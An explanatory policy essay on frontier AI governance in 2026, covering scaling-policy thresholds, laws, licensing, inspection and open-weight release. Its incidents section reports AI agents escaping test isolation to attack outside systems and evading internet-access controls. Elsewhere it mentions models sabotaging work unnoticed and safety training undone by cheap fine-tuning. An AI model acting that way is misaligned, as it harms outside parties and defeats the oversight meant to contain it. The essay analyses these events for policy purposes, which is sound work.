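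### Linking a capability to a safeguard

A safety framework is a set of if-then promises. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, researchers at the institute GovAI, write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. The table summarises the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

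| If a model could | Anthropic's own plan | What it thinks every developer should show |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep at least its present filters, user checks and security | Individuals and small teams gain little, even by stealing the model |
| Replace one of the few experts able to design new weapons of this kind | Extend the same protections to more kinds of request | The same holds for well-funded attackers |
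| Sabotage important work without anyone noticing | Publish its assessment of the risk | The model won't do so |
| Speed up AI research dramatically | Log and analyse all critical development work, and research stronger security | Not even a leading state or the company's own chief executive could use the model to cause a catastrophe |

The protections in the first row include programs called classifiers, which block dangerous questions and answers. Trusted researchers can get exemptions, and outsiders can earn rewards for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic commits only to the middle column. It recommends the last column to the whole industry and promises to follow it only under certain conditions.

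Any such promise requires someone to decide whether a model has reached the threshold, and Anthropic has found this harder than it expected. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't prove the risk is high. Laboratory trials would provide better evidence, but by the time one finishes, more powerful models are available. Anthropic prudently applied the safeguards anyway, but the uncertainty weakened its case for asking governments and rivals to do the same.

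The threshold for AI research depends even more on judgement. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. If a normal year's progress amounts to a ninefold increase in effective computing power, two years' progress in one would be an 81-fold increase.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told American securities regulators that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment concluding that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true. Anthropic must get an outside review if a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold, or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust,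 which helps oversee the company, asks for one. It isn't clear that a forecast about later models automatically triggers a review, and unless the trust asks for one, Anthropic itself decides.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first framework became famous for a system of safety levels that "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic removed this commitment in February 2026. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

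In its longer explanation, the company argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful developer stops and the others carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. This closely resembles Varian's weakest-link result, in which nobody gains by being more careful than the least careful participant. The problem is real, but every company in the race can make the same argument and cite the others' carelessness as a reason for its own.

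Williams and Freund add that the old promise was weaker than it looked. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless rival. The second version extended this exception to any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many people thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them. The promise also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could require very expensive safeguards or a halt.

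Three conditional commitments replaced it:

- If Anthropic has a very capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will match or exceed them, and delay if necessary.
- If one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a serious effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

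The cases for pausing listed in Anthropic's policy leave out the most likely one, in which several companies are close together in AI development and at least one of them is careless. The policy says Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but this is a statement of intent that outsiders can't enforce.

In return, Anthropic now publishes a report on its risks every three to six months and a list of non-binding safety goals, on which it publicly grades itself. One goal was to build an internal system that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met this goal in October, almost three months early. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to prefer it to a promise the company would probably have broken. They still object that Anthropic is largely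 assessing itself, and worry that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing more in exchange.

Anthropic has since shown that it can slow down without a rule. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, although no security incident had forced the delay. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is using the time to protect the model's weights and improve the model's behaviour, is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay, because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With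 A Press Office* (2026), a repost on a political website.

Amodei thinks a good example can spread. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how he asked new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. Those companies then became more interested in the practice, an effect he calls a race to the top. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company which has to lead the race to set an example also makes the race faster. The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 supports Amodei, but copying those documents was much easier than accepting a six-week delay would be. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less constrained rivals, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some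 big questions*.

### What the law requires

The law can remove some of this pressure by requiring the same precautions of everyone. So far it mostly requires large developers to write down their precautions and report when something goes wrong.

| | Who it covers | Main duties | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, stricter tier | Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft, report serious incidents | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
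| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The companies that signed it | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | None |

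The EU's rules go furthest, because they require developers to reduce risks as well as describe them. Under a lower tier of the rules, developers of less powerful general-purpose models must document how they made the models and respect copyright. Companies can use a code of practice as a recognised way to comply, but they can also refuse to sign it, as Meta did in 2025, and try to show compliance another way.

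New York's law resembles California's, which has been in force since January 2026. Illinois SB 315 also targets large frontier developers. A federal law could override all three. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a draft bill by Anthropic that leaked in the autumn would have replaced much state law. thezvi quotes Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, who objected that the bill would also have made it very hard for the federal government to block a model. Amodei now wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. He also wants companies to remain liable for the harm they cause even when they have followed the rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Congress may be more receptive after January, when Democrats take control of both houses. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, discusses what they might do.

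President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House accord on 29 September. Its great weakness is that nobody can enforce it. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

The thresholds in the table are nearly the opposite of a competence test. A company with thousands of engineers and a large security team has to publish a framework, while a start-up with twenty employees and no security team usually doesn't. The thresholds roughly measure how much harm a model could do, assuming that more computing power makes it more dangerous. American regulators propose something similar for microreactors, which would get an easier licence because an accident would release so little radiation. This approach is reasonable and spares small firms paperwork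 they can't afford.

But computing power is a much worse guide to harm than a reactor's radioactive contents. If the computing needed for a given level of performance keeps halving about every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated, then in three years a model as capable as one that took 10²⁶ operations would need only about 4 × 10²⁴, which is below both the New York and the EU threshold. A company could then build a model as dangerous as those the rules were written for without being subject to them.

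A user can also make a model more dangerous with very little computing power. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples for less than 20 cents. Under the EU's guidelines, someone who modifies a model counts as its provider only if the change is significant, which depends largely on the computing power used. The guidelines therefore don't cover the small changes that matter most for safety.

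### Licensing developers

Under a licensing system, a developer would have to satisfy a regulator before it trained or released a powerful model. Amodei's proposal comes close. It would require a risk assessment before training, tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and the same access for evaluators as for employees. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. Regulators could stop a company from training or using a model whose safeguards were inadequate for its abilities.

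The best argument for a licence is that some mistakes can't be undone. After a developer has published a model's weights or lost them to a thief, a fine can't get them back. A licence would also remove the excuse that competitors are less careful, at least within one country, because the same regulator could stop them too. It would also take the final decision away from a company that profits from going ahead.

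But a regulator needs to know what to test. The American nuclear regulator can examine a reactor operator on a simulator because decades of experience have shown what a good operator does when a pump fails. Nobody has comparable experience of running an AI company safely. Anthropic admits in its own policy that it can't yet specify which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. Vague licensing criteria would give officials a lot of discretion, which can work badly for applicants, as the secret American framework for choosing trusted partners shows.

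Critics also distrust the people who would write the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei worries about the behaviour of AI but not of the officials who could switch it off. According to Freedom Bunker, he also expects rules for large companies to let those companies "close the club behind them". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's earlier essay. He agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should police itself and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. Karpf's objection supports having a strong public regulator, which is what Le Pogam fears.

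Others think a licence would permit too much. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that humans couldn't control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei answers that a ban or a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and the benefits of AI are too great. His answer depends on his belief that companies can build such systems safely, and he has written that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise.

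A narrow licence for computer security seems defensible now. Experts already know how to test whether a company could stop a thief from copying its model weights, and a company that fails could fix specific faults and apply again. Licensing developers for general competence will have to wait until someone can describe that competence well enough to test it.

### What the incidents of 2026 show

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could break into computers. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they attacked Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably done it.

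OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks that summer. In September another agent got past the controls on its internet access during training. OpenAI then paused training and much other work with its most capable models until it had better safeguards, and shelved a planned release.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had entered real companies' systems in three incidents, according to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*. It later reported a fourth. All four happened during an outside partner's cybersecurity tests, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026). Anthropic wrote to Congress that a misconfigured test best explained the incidents and that there was no sign of misaligned goals, but it later backed away from this account, according to Calvin's criticisms, which thezvi reproduces. The company halted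 outside tests of this kind and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

Agents from Meta and Google also reached outside systems during tests or training that year. Meta delayed a new model over safety and security concerns.

These four companies would have ranked near the top of AI developers by money, talent and published safety research. After the incidents, that ranking looks as unreliable as one that put Japan near the top for nuclear safety before Fukushima. The victim noticed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and this delay is especially worrying because a developer can't learn from small failures it doesn't see.

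The incidents don't show that smaller developers are safer. Suppose an agent breaks out of its test once in every 100,000 runs, whoever runs it. A company that runs a million tests a year will have about ten breakouts a year, while one that runs 10,000 will have about one a decade. The large company also has more capable agents and more people watching them, so it will cause, notice and report more incidents even if it is more careful. A small developer with no recorded incidents may have been careful, lucky or bad at keeping records.

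All these incidents happened before or outside an ordinary product release. Rules that apply only when a company sells a model would not have covered them, nor would a programme that vets customers. Calvin criticises Anthropic's separate framework for complying with the law because it has no binding provisions on how the company uses its models internally. Amodei's proposal would cover internal training and use, which is probably its most useful part.

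### Whether AI companies could inspect each other

After Three Mile Island, American reactor owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect and grade each other's plants. Frontier AI companies have some of the same reasons to do this. There are only a few of them, and a disaster at any one could turn the public and the government against them all. They could also learn a lot from each other. OpenAI and Anthropic both had agents escape from hacking tests in the same year, and a shared account of the first escape would have been useful to the second company before it ran its tests.

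The AI industry also lacks other conditions that INPO relied on. Unlike reactor owners, AI companies compete on the research that an inspector would need to see. INPO had the backing of a regulator and a common insurer, but no American agency has a general power to stop an AI company from training a model, and no single insurer covers all AI companies. Their chief executives could ignore a bad grade, as the managers at Peach Bottom did for two years. Competition law might also limit agreements between rivals, particularly agreements to delay products.

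Placing outside evaluators in each company is a more realistic start. Anthropic has given six outside researchers the same access to its internal systems as employees. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes full-time auditors at AI companies to check that they obey an international ban on certain research. It cites the American nuclear regulator, which has kept resident inspectors at power plants since 1978. Such auditors would work just as well for ordinary safety rules. But resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant failed to make the owner inspect a corroding reactor lid, so evaluators also need someone with the power to act on the problems they find.

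Who pays the evaluator also matters. Anthropic's policy is to bar outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company and to prefer those whose income doesn't depend entirely on AI developers. But it also plans to invest at least $1 billion over five years in a partnership with Accenture, a consulting firm, to expand the supply of independent assessments. More assessors would be useful, but people will probably doubt their independence if the AI industry finances them.

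The Korea Times article suggests using securities law instead. Since 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required American public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, and many must have an outside auditor check the result. Similar rules could cover a listed AI company's safety controls, with executives facing penalties for misleading investors. Auditors would then have a regulator's backing. But financial auditors can rely on detailed standards that AI assessors don't yet have, and shareholders mainly care about harm that lowers the share price. An accident that mostly harmed outsiders might not lower it much.

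An AI version of INPO could begin with security and escaped agents, where the companies' interests overlap most. Members would send staff to each other's test facilities, report near misses within days, and let a public agency see every peer-review grade. If the grades were kept as secret as INPO's, outsiders would again be unable to tell whether peer review was working.

### When the weights are public

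A company's precautions at its own data centre don't protect a model that anybody can download. Open-weight models are only about four months behind closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI figures reported by Hürriyet Daily News in November 2026. In 2024 Epoch had put the gap at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Amodei puts the lead of American models over Chinese ones at 6 to 12 months, but this is a different comparison, and he has a commercial interest in it. Open-weight models may also be further behind than average in the skills an attacker needs.

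Users value open-weight models. In August these models processed more than half of the text handled by Vercel, a platform that sends requests to many models, up from 13 percent in April. A good open-weight model can cost half as much as a comparable closed one, and a hospital can run it without sending patients' records abroad.

The danger of releasing a model's weights openly is that nobody can take them back. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that licence terms are a weak substitute for recall, since people in China allegedly used Meta's models for military purposes that the licence forbade. Well-meaning users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they train it further, and ordinary tests often don't reveal the damage.

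Özcan and colleagues want developers to release models in tiers. A developer would publish the weights only with credible evidence that it could control the risks, and would otherwise offer limited access. Their proposal fits the rule that an irreversible step needs stronger evidence beforehand. But they found no common standard for that evidence, so one company can publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous. This problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, remains even if most developers judge the risks more carefully.

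Gomes argues that restriction can make matters worse. About 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of these offer the chips that AI needs, so for much of the world downloading a model is the most practical way to have its own AI. If governments block such downloads without providing an alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to smuggled chips, foreign suppliers and unapproved tools that nobody monitors. The evidence includes an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent of whom knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden public AI tools.

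This evidence is too weak to support the argument. The smuggling shows what happens when governments restrict chips, and the survey is about employees who ignore company rules, probably often by using a closed model such as ChatGPT. Neither shows that people would find equally dangerous substitutes if a developer kept its weights private. Gomes also notes that the 20-cent attack worked on a closed model whose developer let customers train it further. But that developer, unlike someone who publishes weights, can inspect the training examples, close the account and repair the weakness.

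Gomes would build safeguards into chips instead of restricting models, starting with three rules. Chips would produce a signed record of any large training run. The most capable models would run only on approved hardware, so that nobody could secretly copy them. Chips would also have to check in regularly with an authority or lose some of their abilities. An international body with a role similar to the IAEA's would oversee this.

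The first and third rules could help verify an agreement between governments. The second would make a model much less open, because users could no longer run it on whatever computer they chose. The plan would also leave out small models that run on a laptop and, as Gomes accepts, the billions of dollars' worth of chips already in use. So it can't replace a decision about whether to publish a particular model in the next few years.

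Tiered release is the better rule for the few models that would significantly help someone cause irreparable harm. For other models, openness has large benefits, and withholding a model that will have a free equivalent in four months achieves little unless someone uses that time to prepare.

### Preparing for models that anyone can have

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society should rely mainly on resilience, meaning its ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm. They point out that a model often can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one. For example, a persuasive email may be advertising or an attempt to steal a password, and the text alone doesn't show which. The email provider is better placed to block the message because it can see who sent it and how many others received it. The provider's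 filter also works against a fraudster who writes emails without AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that restricting AI to a few companies creates a new danger. If everyone depends on a handful of models, one flaw can affect all users at once, and fewer people outside those companies learn how to defend themselves. The restrictions would also need to get stricter as training gets cheaper, until governments were monitoring a large part of ordinary computing.

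Helen Toner, an AI policy expert and former member of OpenAI's board, proposes a compromise in an essay from the same year. She describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between when a leading developer first achieves a dangerous capability and when it becomes cheap and widely available. Society can't contain the capability forever, but it can use the buffer to prepare. In this view, staged access and a reluctance to publish weights are useful mainly because they give defenders time.

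The buffer's usefulness depends on its length relative to the time a defence takes. Glasswing's short head start was long enough for Firefox, but most of the flaws Anthropic reported in open-source software were still unrepaired months later. A browser maker can manage with a four-month buffer, but a volunteer maintainer or a small hospital may not be able to.

Precautions are harder in biology. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus, and this works whether an attacker used an open model, a closed one or a textbook. But an attacker can look for a company that doesn't check, and closing that gap requires laws in many countries, which usually take years to pass. A laboratory trial may also take longer than the interval between models, in which case the buffer could end before anyone has confirmed the danger.

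Some harm also spreads faster than any defence can respond. A bank can reverse a fraudulent payment and a company can restore its files from a backup, but a pandemic can kill many people before a vaccine is ready. In 2020 governments approved the first widely used COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was remarkably quick, yet well over a million people had already died. A deliberately designed virus could spread further in that time. Good hospitals and early-warning systems would save many lives, but it would still be unreasonable to publish a model that could help an amateur start such an outbreak.

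Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the attacker would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and that governments should control those whatever happens to AI. That is a good reason to spend much more on DNA screening and pandemic preparation now. Developers can also use it as a fairly clear test for releasing weights. The more a dangerous use depends on something that others can see and stop, such as an order for DNA, the safer it is to rely on resilience. If a model ever made mass harm possible with a laptop and ordinary supplies, screening would not help, and the only precaution left would be the developer's decision not to release the weights.
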